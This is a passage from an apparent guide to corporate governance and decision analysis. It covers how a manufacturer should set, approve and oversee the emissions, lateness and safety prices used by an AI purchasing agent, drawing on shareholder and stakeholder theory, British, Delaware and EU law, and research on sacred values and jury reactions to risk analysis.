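*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) keeps Friedman's premise that managers work for the shareholders but drops the assumption that shareholders want only money. People who pay extra for an electric car because they worry about pollution may want the companies they own shares in to make similar choices.

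In their model, a company chooses between a dirty option, with profit π_dirty and harm d to outsiders, and a clean option with profit π_clean and no harm. Each shareholder gives harm to others a weight λ between 0 (only profit matters) and 1 (a euro of harm matters as much as a euro of profit). A shareholder asked to vote will choose the clean option if

λ > (π_dirty − π_clean) / d

The same test applies to bids B and C if d is the difference in harm between them. C costs 120,000 euros more than B but is one point more punctual, which is worth 24,000 euros, so choosing C lowers profit by 96,000 euros. It also avoids 700 tonnes of emissions. If each tonne does 200 euros of harm, d is 140,000 euros, and a shareholder will vote for C only if their λ is above 96,000 / 140,000, or about 0.69. C would win a shareholder vote if the median λ were above that threshold.

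The model also helps to interpret an implied price. Leaving aside any commercial benefit of low emissions, a shareholder would choose a price of λ times the harm per tonne, so 80 euros corresponds to a λ of 0.4. The finance head's 33 euros corresponds to about 0.17 and the sustainability head's 150 euros to 0.75, if both accept the figure of 200 euros of harm per tonne. But they may disagree partly about how much harm a tonne does, which is a question for climate economists, and only the rest of their disagreement would be about how much that harm should matter to the company. Since λ cannot exceed 1, the price should never exceed the harm. If a tonne did only 100 euros of harm, even a shareholder with a λ of 1 would vote against C, because it would give up 96,000 euros of profit to prevent 70,000 euros of harm.

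Friedman could reply that the company should buy the cheaper component and let shareholders give the savings to a good cause. Hart and Zingales agree when the good cause is separate from the business, as with corporate donations to charity, but not when profit and harm come from the same activity and shareholders cannot cheaply undo the harm. In their example, Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines, and shareholders who dislike mass shootings would probably achieve less by spending their dividends on gun control than by stopping the sales. Emissions are a less clear case, because if shareholders could reliably prevent a tonne elsewhere for 50 euros, the manufacturer would waste their money by paying 80. Injuries at a supplier's factory would be harder to offset.

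Hart and Zingales suggest that directors put fundamental choices to a shareholder vote or poll, which is now quick and cheap. But funds hold most shares in listed companies, so fund managers must either ask their own investors or guess what they want. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), notes that some shareholders already press companies to take actions that may lower market value. The manufacturer's board would learn much more about its owners from a poll than from Friedman's generalization. However, outvoted shareholders would still have to pay for choices they opposed, which was Friedman's complaint about shareholder activists. People who own no shares would count only as far as shareholders cared about them.

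### Stakeholders as ends in themselves

Stakeholder theorists reject that last limitation. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect an organization's pursuit of its objectives or is affected by it. Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston, in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation* (1995), separated three claims that writers often confused: that companies attend to many groups, that doing so improves their performance, and that each group's legitimate interests have value in their own right. They considered the third claim, a moral one, fundamental. Evidence that firms with satisfied employees earn more cannot establish it, because a firm could accept that evidence and still treat employees only as a means to profit.

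Donaldson and Preston defended the moral claim partly through the idea of property. Owning something has never included the right to use it regardless of the harm to others, so shareholders' ownership of a company does not show that only their interests count. This is a persuasive reply to anyone who thinks ownership alone determines whose interests count, but it does not establish a price for a tonne of emissions or who should choose one.

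In practice, the company's leaders make the choice, and Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, think stakeholder governance fails for this reason. They accept that companies seriously harm stakeholders and would like governments to prevent it by law. But they object that its supporters let directors decide which groups count and how to balance their interests. Outsiders cannot tell whether directors chose a balance in good faith, so directors become less accountable to shareholders without becoming accountable to anyone else. Directors also have incentives to favour shareholders; those at S&P 500 companies, for example, receive more than half of their pay in shares.

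The best evidence for this comes from their study with Kobi Kastiel of companies sold to private equity firms, which buy whole companies and run them for financial return. The study covered sizeable sales from 2000 to 2019 in American states whose laws let directors consider stakeholders. Shareholders received large premiums over the market price, and executives often secured payments or continued employment for themselves. They almost never negotiated any limit on the buyer's freedom to fire employees. Directors did no more for stakeholders in states that required them to consider these interests than in states that merely allowed it. They might do more in everyday purchasing, since after a sale they may never have to deal with the workforce again, but a sale is also a time when employees badly need protection.

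Explicit weights would answer part of this objection. Bebchuk and Tallarita ask whether directors should convert every effect into money and how they should then balance the results. A published set of implied prices answers both questions, and outsiders can check it. But the directors' incentives would remain. Directors who would not bargain for employees in a sale will probably not choose high prices on their behalf either, and they may choose weights that only look generous. For example, a board could announce weights of 0.30 on emissions, 0.50 on cost and 0.20 on lateness, then widen the emissions range from 2,000 tonnes to 20,000. This would cut the implied price of emissions from 120 euros a tonne to 12 without changing the weights. Companies should therefore publish prices as well as weights.

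### Groups that managers overlook

Somebody has to list the people to consult before any of these theories can be applied. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), by Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood, describes how managers tend to do this. How much attention they give a group depends on whether it has power over the firm, whether its claim seems legitimate, and whether the claim is urgent. A group with all three attributes gets prompt attention, and a group with only one gets little.

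Groups with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power are the hard case. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call them dependent stakeholders because they need someone more powerful to act for them. They give the example of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, where local residents had to rely on the state government and the courts.

In the purchasing example, the finance head can block a budget and the production manager can complain when the line stops, but people who live beside a supplier's plant can do neither. If the analyst invites only the people whose cooperation the project needs, these neighbours will be left out, and no formula for combining the participants' weights can include theirs. The objectives may also omit what matters to them. The manufacturer's three objectives do not include pollution of a local river, so the agent gives it a weight of zero even though nobody chose that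 weight.

The theory describes what managers do, so a firm that used it to decide whom to invite would turn managers' bias into policy. It would be better for the analyst to ask who is affected by each thing a contract changes, and then find someone to speak for any affected group that isn't represented. A trade union at the supplier or a local environmental group could do this. They may exaggerate or represent only some of the people affected, but the manufacturer can allow for that more easily than it can guess at objections it has never heard.

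### What company law requires

The law makes directors responsible for these trade-offs without setting the rates. Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, directors of British companies must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, who are usually its shareholders. In doing so, they must have regard to matters including long-term consequences, employees, relationships with suppliers and customers, and the environment. The Act's official notes call this principle "enlightened shareholder value".

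A British board could price emissions at 80 euros a tonne if its directors honestly believed that lower emissions would benefit shareholders, perhaps by keeping customers who ask about them. To the extent that the company has purposes other than benefiting its members, directors must pursue those instead. Directors owe this duty to the company, so a supplier's neighbours cannot sue them for choosing a low price.

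Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, has a similar rule for ordinary companies. Their directors may consider other groups only as far as this serves stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's summary of a recent case, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Courts rarely enforce this limit, because the business judgment rule makes them defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. Hart and Zingales observe that the rule protects nearly any decision unless the directors enrich themselves or openly admit they are not maximizing value.

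In a 2010 case about the website Craigslist, which Bebchuk and Tallarita quote, the judge refused to accept a policy that "specifically, clearly and admittedly" sought not to maximize economic value for stockholders. Written weights could amount to such an admission. A human buyer who picks C can mention cost, risk and reputation without saying how much each mattered. An emissions price of 80 euros a tonne in a settings file, with no commercial reason given, is much harder to explain. An ordinary Delaware company should record the business case for each price beside it. If a price has no business case, the board needs legal advice before it switches the agent on.

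A Delaware company can also be a public benefit corporation. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute doesn't set rates for this balance either. It treats a director as having met the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the affected people themselves, and only stockholders can sue over the balance. To sue, they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

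In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery first applied these rules to the sale of control of a company. According to Cooley, MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed cash and gave two lenders an option to raise their stake from about 25% to 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. The court held that the usual duty to seek the best price did not apply, and dismissed the case because the stockholders had not alleged that the directors were uninformed about all three interests. It did not say how much each interest should have counted. A record of how directors arrived at a set of weights would therefore help to defend their decision, but the ruling gives stakeholders little reason to expect a court to change the weights.

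Public benefit corporations must also report to stockholders at least every two years on the objectives the board has set and the standards it uses to measure progress. A company with a decision agent could list the agent's implied prices in this report. The statute doesn't require them, but they would show readers what the objectives meant in practice.

### Workers' rights over the agent

In some countries, employees have stronger rights than other stakeholders, though these rights usually concern how technology affects them at work. German employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures, and the council may bring in an expert to assess it. The employer also needs the council's agreement before introducing technology to monitor employees' behaviour or performance,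 and the courts have applied this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring. If the employer and council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

A purchasing agent may well fall under this rule if it records which buyers overrode its recommendations and how often. The works council could then negotiate over what the agent logs and who sees it, but it would have no right to set the price of a tonne of emissions. If an agent draws up staff rotas, the council would have a say in the trade-offs themselves, because the Act also requires its agreement on when the working day begins and ends. A German employer therefore could not decide alone how much extra labour cost to accept to spare people a late shift.

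The European Union's AI Act gives employees less. It places duties on deployers, the organizations that use an AI system in their work, and most of these duties apply only to uses the Act classes as high-risk. These uses include hiring, evaluating workers and allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or traits. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they operate, keep their logs and tell affected workers and their representatives before using them at work. The Act does not require employers to obtain workers' agreement. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for employment uses until December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date applies.

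Comparing companies' bids for a component is not on the high-risk list, so these duties probably would not apply to the manufacturer's agent. They might apply if the firm also used the agent's records to rate its buyers.

### Policy or abdication

Boards already delegate nearly all purchasing. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* requires that a company's affairs be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, which allows managers, and by extension their software, to do the work. Directors must be natural persons, so the agent could not be a director of a Delaware company. The section also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. It does not mention software, so a board that receives proposed weights would be safer if a named manager presented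 them and could explain where they came from.

Some organizations have gone further than Delaware would allow. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board in 2025. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Most boards use AI more modestly. Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, with work such as planning agendas and analysing issues before meetings.

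Formal rules on AI are less common than AI use. Jørgensen and Heide (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, cite a Deloitte survey from July 2026 in which most public companies lacked AI policies specific to the board. They also report that 49% of directors are reviewing which board decisions should stay with humans. That figure comes from Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards and employs Jørgensen, so it may overstate the general level of interest. None of these figures measures how many boards have reviewed the trade-offs made by agents lower in the company. Those trade-offs may affect stakeholders more than an AI summary of board papers does.

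A board that fixes weights in advance and lets an agent apply them is arguably still exercising its own judgement, as directors must. Section 173 of the UK Companies Act 2006, for example, requires them to exercise independent judgement. When a board sets a minimum rate of return for new investments, it uses its judgement once for a whole class of cases, and few people would call that an abdication. Setting prices for lateness and emissions is much the same. It may even involve more judgement than the usual alternative, in which a busy buyer makes the trade-off and the board never learns what it was.

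The comparison fails if the directors don't know what they are approving. A director shown weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 may have little idea what decisions they will lead to. Directors should see the prices the weights imply, which bids would have won past tenders at those prices, and the prices at which the winner changes. In the present tender, with emissions at 80 euros a tonne, B wins as long as a point of lateness is priced between 11,200 and 64,000 euros. A board that knows this can approve B's likely win without having to believe that 24,000 euros a point is exactly right.

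It also fails if nobody revisits the weights when circumstances change. If stocks ran so low that a point of lateness cost 70,000 euros, C would be the better bid by 6,000 euros, but an agent still using 24,000 would choose B. The board should therefore set an expiry date for the weights and list the events that return a decision to a person, such as a bid outside the approved ranges. It should also adopt the weights by a resolution that it can repeal at its next meeting. Signing a contract with a customer or an investor to keep the weights would be a much bigger step, because the board might then be unable to change them when it had good reason to.

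### An allocation for the purchasing agent

Suppose the manufacturer is an ordinary company with outside shareholders and a works council. The prices of lateness and emissions need different treatment, because stoppage records can largely settle the price of lateness, while the price of emissions also depends on whose interests count.

| | Price of lateness | Price of emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Production manager, from stoppage and overtime records | Head of sustainability, with separate figures for harm per tonne and commercial benefit |
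| Must be consulted | Finance, purchasing | Finance, purchasing, shareholders (by poll), someone speaking for affected outsiders |
| Approves | Chief executive, within limits set by the board | Board |
| May change it | Chief executive, between 18,000 and 30,000 euros a point; otherwise the board | Board only |
| Can appeal | Any department affected, bidders on errors of fact | The same, plus the outsiders' representative |

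The manufacturer should consult its works council about the agent's records before the agent goes live, and obtain its agreement where the law requires it. The purchasing manager runs the agent day to day and may suspend it at any time, but may not change its prices, because someone under pressure to meet a budget could lower the price of emissions until the cheapest bid won. The agent must have no access to these settings. Its vendor's built-in priorities are only proposals until someone with the authority to approve them in the company does so.

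The board itself sets the price of emissions because this may mean spending shareholders' money on other people, and the directors will have to answer for it. In Britain, the Chartered Governance Institute's *Directors' general duties under the Companies Act 2006* recommends a clear schedule of matters that only the board may decide, and the emissions price should be one of them. The poll of shareholders informs the board's decision but does not bind it. If shareholders would accept 80 euros a tonne and the board can find only 30 euros of commercial benefit, the directors should take legal advice on the other 50 before approving the full price. The outsiders' representative has no vote, but the board should record what the representative requested and why it agreed or refused.

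The chief executive can change the weight on lateness within a set band, so the company can respond to new stoppage figures without calling a board meeting. Supplier B still wins the present tender at any weight in that band, as long as the weight on emissions stays at 80 euros a tonne. The chief executive should record the new evidence for each change, and should not change the weight between the opening of the bids and the award, when it would be easy to work out which supplier the change would favour.

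Appeals about facts and appeals about weights need separate routes. If a bidder says that the agent recorded 9% late deliveries when the true figure was 4%, a purchasing officer who did not handle the tender can check the figure within a few days, before anyone signs the contract. A complaint that 80 euros is the wrong price for a tonne of emissions should go to a committee of directors, and the head of sustainability, who proposed the price, should not rule on it. If the committee agrees with the complaint, the new price should apply from the next tender, because bidders in the current tender prepared their offers under the old price.

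## Choosing objectives, ranges and hard limits

The people who approve the agent's prices first need a list of objectives to price. The purchasing example has only three, but a real team would begin with a longer, messier list that still left some out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite Nutt (1998), who found that firms often use too few criteria to evaluate strategic options and that they make better decisions with a wider set.

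### From concerns to ends

Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) describes how to build the list. The analyst asks each person separately, so that nobody anchors on the first speaker's ideas. Useful questions include what the person would want if there were no constraints, what makes a bad option bad, and what other stakeholders probably care about. The manufacturer might list a dozen concerns, including price, late deliveries, production stoppages, emissions, injuries at the supplier's factory and "a supplier we already know".

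The analyst then asks why each concern matters, to separate ends, which matter for their own sake, from means, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. For example, a familiar supplier probably matters because its deliveries are predictable, so familiarity can come off the list once lateness is on it.

It isn't always obvious when to stop asking why an objective matters. In Keeney's example, the US Environmental Protection Agency could aim to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or the resulting illness. Each objective in this sequence is closer to what matters than the one before, but it can also be achieved in more ways, including some the decision makers may not control. "The company's survival" would be a poor objective for a purchasing agent because most of what affects it has nothing to do with purchasing.

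Asking stakeholders why they want something can also remove a conflict. BC Hydro, a publicly owned electricity company in British Columbia, wanted to divert the Puntledge River through its turbines, while kayakers wanted more water left in the river. Industry Canada's *Triple Bottom Line and Structured Decision-Making* (2009) describes how the two sides discussed their reasons and tested different flows. They found that the kayakers needed only a limited amount of water, in daylight, from Friday to Sunday, with enough notice to plan a trip. BC Hydro already released water before storms to prevent floods, so it began announcing these releases and moved as much of the water as it could to weekend days, without losing any electricity. An analyst who had started by asking how much electricity people would give up for more water in the river would have measured a trade-off that was largely unnecessary.

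### Counting each harm once

Suppose the manufacturer's list still includes both late deliveries and production stoppages. If each percentage point of late deliveries stops the line for four hours a year, and each hour costs 6,000 euros, a point of lateness costs 24,000 euros, which is the price the agent already uses. If the analyst now adds stoppages as a fourth objective, at 6,000 euros an hour, the agent counts 24,000 euros against a bid for one more point of lateness and another 24,000 for the stoppages it causes, so it will pay up to 48,000 euros to avoid 24,000 euros of harm.

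The double counting is hard to see in the weights. If stoppages range over 40 hours, to match the ten-point range for lateness, the weights become about 0.38 on cost, 0.23 on late deliveries, 0.23 on stoppages and 0.15 on emissions. The weight on late deliveries has fallen from 0.30, so the manufacturer seems to care less about punctuality, but late deliveries and stoppages overlap, and their combined weight is 0.46. Supplier B still wins this tender. If the list also included idle labour, the same hours would be counted a third time, a point of lateness would cost 72,000 euros, and supplier C would beat B by 8,000 euros.

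To find such overlaps, the analyst can ask whether anyone would pay to improve one objective if the other stayed the same. If the production manager would pay nothing for fewer late deliveries once the hours of stoppage were fixed, the analyst should drop one of the two. Lateness is usually better to keep, because the manufacturer can estimate it from a supplier's record. If defective parts also stop the line, the analyst should add the rate of defects as a separate objective and leave stoppages out.

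### Scales and ranges

Choosing a scale can involve a value judgement, as in Keeney's example of measuring loss of life. A count of deaths treats a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old alike, but a count of expected years lost (66 and 6) makes the child's death eleven times as bad. The percentage of late deliveries likewise treats a day's delay and a week's delay as equally bad. If one supplier is a day late with nine loads in a hundred and another is a week late with four, the second has the better percentage but a total delay of 28 days, compared with nine for the first. The manufacturer should count days if long delays are what stop the line.

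Each range should cover the bids that the manufacturer could plausibly receive while the settings are in force. Past tenders are a good guide. People need to see the ranges before they give weights, because a weight can't be interpreted without its range.

### Testing for independence

The additive model works only if the trade-off between two objectives does not depend on the level of a third. To test this, the analyst might ask the production manager how much more the company should pay to cut late deliveries from 9% to 4% when both bids have emissions of 600 tonnes, and then ask again at 2,300 tonnes. The two answers should be about the same. The analyst then asks how much more the company should pay to cut emissions, once when few deliveries are late and once when many are. Only the pairs that include cost need testing, because if they all pass, the remaining pairs do too.

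When a test fails, according to *Value-Focused Thinking*, the list of objectives has usually left out an end or treated a means as an end. For example, on-time delivery and a supplier's spare stock interact because both are means of keeping the line running. Cutting late deliveries by five points might prevent 20 hours of stoppage if the supplier holds two days of stock, but only two hours if it holds thirty days. If bidders hold different amounts of stock, the analyst should replace both objectives with expected hours of stoppage, valued at 6,000 euros an hour. This is the only case in which stoppages are a better objective than lateness, although someone must then forecast them for every bid.

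### One list or several

Stakeholders who disagree about a decision can often share a list of objectives. *Multiple-Objective Decision Analysis Involving Multiple Stakeholders* (Keller, Simon and Wang, 2009) gives the example of two American professional societies that merged to form INFORMS, the main society for operations research. The shared list covered cost, the quality of products such as conferences and journals, the field's public image, its diversity, and how well the societies ran (reproduced in Keller, 2015, *Multi-Objective Multi-Stakeholder Decision Analysis*). People could weight these objectives differently and so disagree about the merger.

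A shared list also worked for plans to distribute potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid after a nuclear accident. Keller notes that regions may choose different plans because they have different trade-offs, or because they expect different results from the same plan.

Feng, Keller and Zheng (2008), in *Modeling Multi-Objective Multi-Stakeholder Decisions*, recommend a shared list of objectives when the stakeholders' main categories of objectives do not seriously conflict, and separate lists otherwise. Their main example of separate lists is the canning company StarKist's choice of tuna suppliers. Dolphins tend to swim near tuna off the west coast of the Americas, so fishing boats there caught and killed dolphins in their nets. StarKist could keep buying within the legal limits on dolphin deaths, press for fewer deaths, or refuse tuna from boats that set nets on dolphins.

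Monika Winn and Robin Keller later reconstructed what each party wanted. The dolphin-safe option did well on all eight of the environmental groups' detailed objectives and badly on eight of the San Diego fishing fleet's ten. The fleet wanted to protect its boats and family businesses. The environmental groups wanted to save dolphins, but also to attract donations and celebrity supporters. StarKist had no reason to adopt the groups' fundraising as an objective, though knowing about it would have helped it predict how hard the groups would campaign.

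StarKist's list of objectives also changed. In ordinary times its overall aim was to maximize profit, and the dolphin-safe option did badly on all four cost objectives. In the crisis its aim became survival, public image took up more of the list, and the same option rated well overall. In April 1990 StarKist's owner, Heinz, announced that it would sell only dolphin-safe tuna, and its two main rivals followed within hours, according to Danaher and Mark. Winn and Keller did their analysis after the event and based StarKist's ratings on interviews with its executives, so the crisis list may partly reflect an effort to justify the choice.

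Groups can also be too broad. Feng and colleagues teach a case about a proposed Home Depot store in a small Californian city. The case originally had a single group for other local businesses. Students playing that group asked whether they competed with Home Depot or benefited from it, and the teachers split the group in two.

An agent needs a single list of objectives because it calculates one overall value for each bid. Starting with separate lists is still a good approach. Keeney and colleagues did this for West Germany's energy policy, drawing up lists for groups that included the Association of German Industries and the Catholic Church, then combining them into one with eight main objectives. Anyone who doesn't care about an objective on the combined list can give it a weight of zero. The manufacturer's department heads could share a list from the start, but people who live beside a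 supplier's plant should write their own first, because they may raise concerns, such as the river, that nobody in the company is likely to mention.

### How BC Hydro stated its trade-offs

Few companies have gone as far as BC Hydro in stating their trade-offs. In *Value-Focused Thinking about Strategic Decisions at BC Hydro* (1992), Keeney and Timothy McDaniels describe eliciting the company's strategic objectives from three people, arranging them in a hierarchy and choosing a measure for each. They then elicited a utility function to show how much of one objective the company should give up for another. Senior planners used the results on a range of strategic issues. Three people may be enough when planners can still disagree with the results, but that is a very small group to represent a public utility if software will act on their answers.

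A later study, *Evaluating Improvements in Electric Utility Reliability at British Columbia Hydro*, used judgements from a group of senior planners and two senior vice presidents to compare four ways of making the electricity supply more reliable. It expressed every effect as an equivalent cost. In the simplest version, an option's equivalent cost is its price plus the hours of power cuts multiplied by what the company would pay to avoid one hour. Keeney and McDaniels consulted more widely at another utility, BC Gas. *Identifying and structuring values to guide integrated resource planning at BC gas* reports that they interviewed executives, regulators and interest groups separately, built one set of objectives from the answers, and obtained the trade-offs through a process involving several stakeholders.

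Industry Canada reports that by 2009 BC Hydro required major business cases of $1 million or more to account for environmental, social and financial effects. The main tool was a table of each option's consequences, and the sample table has no weights. In that table, option B has a net present value of $1.25 million and disturbs six hectares of wetland. Option C has a net present value of $850,000 and disturbs four hectares, but is worse than B on soil contamination and reliability. A manager who chose C would give up $400,000 to save two hectares of wetland, which implies a price of at least $200,000 a hectare.

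BC Hydro's purchasing department went further and adopted a system of rankings and weights. Industry Canada credits the system with lowering costs but does not say by how much or whether anything else got worse.

### When to use a hard limit

Some conditions should be hard limits, with no weight. A discount doesn't make it legal to buy from a supplier under sanctions, and a supplier without the capacity to make the component is useless at any price. A company may also make a promise that it intends to keep whatever bids it receives. In 1991, StarKist's policy was to buy no tuna "caught in association with dolphins in the Eastern Tropical Pacific". This limit is well designed because it specifies a practice and a place that a buyer can check, and because buyers don't have to weigh harm to dolphins against price at each purchase.

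People may also be tempted to set a hard limit when they can't agree on a trade-off. Suppose the heads of finance and sustainability disagree about how much to pay for lower emissions, so they exclude any bid above 1,500 tonnes and drop emissions from the weights. The agent would then reject a bid with 1,501 tonnes even if it saved 300,000 euros, and would give a supplier no credit for cutting emissions from 1,499 tonnes to 600. The analyst should ask the managers whether they would want to see the 1,501-tonne bid. If they would, emissions need a weight, perhaps with a limit set high enough that the managers would refuse any bid above it, whatever it saved.

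A limit can also imply a price. If the manufacturer set the limit at 1,000 tonnes, only C would pass. C costs 120,000 euros more than B, but its better punctuality offsets 24,000 of that, so the company would pay 96,000 euros to avoid 700 tonnes, or about 137 euros a tonne. This figure would be different in the next tender. Before approving a limit, the board should see what it would have cost in past tenders and decide who takes over if no bid passes.

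### What "safety always comes first" would cost

"Safety always comes first" sounds like a hard limit, but it sets no level at which a bid is safe enough. Taken literally, it tells the agent to choose the safest bid and to consider cost only when two bids are exactly as safe as each other. To get the same result from the additive model, the price p of preventing one expected death would have to satisfy

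p > ΔC / Δr

for every pair of bids, where ΔC is the extra cost of the safer bid and Δr is the reduction in expected deaths. If the safer bid costs 400,000 euros more and prevents one death in a million years, p must exceed 400 billion euros. Halving the difference in risk doubles this minimum, so no finite price is high enough for every case. Since two bids almost never carry exactly the same risk, cost would practically cease to matter.

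Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, quotes a test that Stephen Breyer, then a judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, applied to spending $100 billion to save ten lives a year for forty years, or $250 million a life. Few people would pay an extra $48,077 for a car that cut their risk of death by 5%, but Breyer calculated that people who valued safety that highly would.

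When Viscusi wrote, the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $9.1 million, based on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If each worker receives an extra $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 workers together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. It is a price for small changes in risk, not what anyone would pay to rescue a particular person.

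The manufacturer can apply the same test to its own spending. Suppose it recently bought a 50,000-euro barrier that will prevent 0.01 expected deaths over its lifetime, and turned down a 200,000-euro ventilation system that would have prevented the same number. Buying the barrier implies a price of at least 5 million euros per death prevented, and turning down the ventilation system implies a price below 20 million. If the upper figure shocks the managers, they may want to reconsider the ventilation system.

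The slogan can still be a good rule for a shift supervisor under pressure to keep a faulty machine running. For the agent, the manufacturer should turn it into limits the agent can check, such as a valid safety certificate and no unresolved serious violations, and then decide how to handle the remaining risk.

### Trade-offs people refuse to make

Some people will refuse to put any price on that remaining risk. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary values is wrong. It calls exchanging a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

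In one of their experiments, 228 people read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, the director could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, the director had one liver for two dying boys. Participants rated the director on several scales from 1 to 7, which the researchers combined into a measure of moral outrage.

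In the taboo version, outrage averaged 5.41 when the director kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when the director saved the boy. It was also higher when the director thought long and hard (4.48) than when the director decided quickly and easily (3.23). In the tragic version, outrage was lower after long thought (3.18) than after a quick decision (4.37). Careful deliberation, which an analyst would encourage, can therefore make a manager look worse.

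The participants were judging a fictional stranger, so their answers do not show that they would have spent without limit themselves. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's actual choices may contradict their claim that a value has infinite weight. Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a sacred value can also make a decision easier, because the person no longer has to weigh anything. An analyst should therefore not record a refusal to trade off a value as an infinite weight, especially as the person may be objecting to the question or to the kind of company that would ask it.

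Asking stakeholders which of two safety measures should get a fixed budget may help, because they would be comparing lives with lives rather than with money. Their answers would show how they weigh different risks, but not how large the budget should be. The question would be misleading if any money saved would go to profit.

### Written prices in court

A jury's outrage can be expensive. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs used an internal memo that valued the lives lost in fuel fires at about $2.40 a car or less, while moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

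Viscusi's main criticism of the memo is that General Motors valued a life too low, at about $200,000. At $7 million a life, the figure economists' estimates supported, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 a car, so a proper analysis would have favoured moving the tank. The case therefore can't show whether jurors would also punish a company for a sound analysis.

Viscusi tested this on 489 people eligible for jury service in an experiment published in 2000 as *Corporate Risk Analysis*, and on 206 more in a sequel. In the versions below, a carmaker had declined a design change that would have cost $4 million per life saved, and people had died as a result. The versions differed in what analysis the company had done.

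| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a life at $800,000, as courts had | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued a life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did | No fewer | $10 million |
| Did an analysis but did not use it (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

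The company that followed the regulator's method received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure acted as an anchor, which jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the results but offers another explanation, that ordinary ideas of justice and blame may conflict with the values behind risk analysis. If so, explaining the analysis better would have only a limited effect. The participants answered a survey without hearing a trial or deliberating, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to real verdicts. The direction of the effect is more credible, because it fits the General Motors case and Tetlock's findings.

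Saying nothing about safety also carries risks. In 2014 General Motors paid a $35 million fine for failing to report faulty ignition switches that had caused at least thirteen deaths. A 315-page investigation for the company mentioned no safety study of the switch, and officials had been told to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi blames this culture on the earlier verdicts. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that the culture followed the verdicts.

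Viscusi proposed a law to stop plaintiffs from using sound risk analyses against companies, but a company can't rely on a proposal. Punitive damages are mainly an American risk, and a price for late deliveries is unlikely to anger anyone. But if the manufacturer sells in the United States and wants its agent to price injuries, it should take legal advice first, use a value at least as high as the regulator's, and keep a record of the safety improvements the price leads to.

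### Trade-offs nobody writes down

People who refuse to set a price are usually told that they set one anyway whenever they choose, and a case from 1982 supports this. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, recalls that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration considered lives too sacred to value when it proposed a rule on warning workers about hazardous chemicals. It counted only the lost earnings and medical expenses that each death would cause, which in effect gave lives a very low price. On those figures the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. The government asked Viscusi to resolve the dispute, and he valued each life at $3 million, about ten times as much. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the government approved the rule.

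The reply does not prove that writing a price down is harmless. Doing so may anger employees as well as jurors, and a company's past choices may imply many different prices, none of which anyone would defend. A human buyer can make a decent decision in each case without setting an exact price, but an agent needs one because it gives no weight to a risk that is missing from its settings.

If the manufacturer's board will not put a monetary value on injuries, the agent should apply the safety limits and then pass the decision to a named person whenever the leading bids differ noticeably in injury risk. That person will still be making a trade-off, but the supplier's workers will at least know whom to ask about it.

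## Asking people for their weights

Once the manufacturer has settled its objectives and ranges, an analyst can ask people how they would trade one objective against another. The resulting weights depend on which standard method the analyst uses, sometimes enough to change which bid wins. The methods would all produce the same weights if people had definite trade-offs and reported them without error.

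In the examples below, the analyst interviews one of the manufacturer's directors. The ranges are still 1.4 to 1.0 million euros a year, 12% to 2% of deliveries late, and 2,500 to 500 tonnes of emissions.

### Swing weighting

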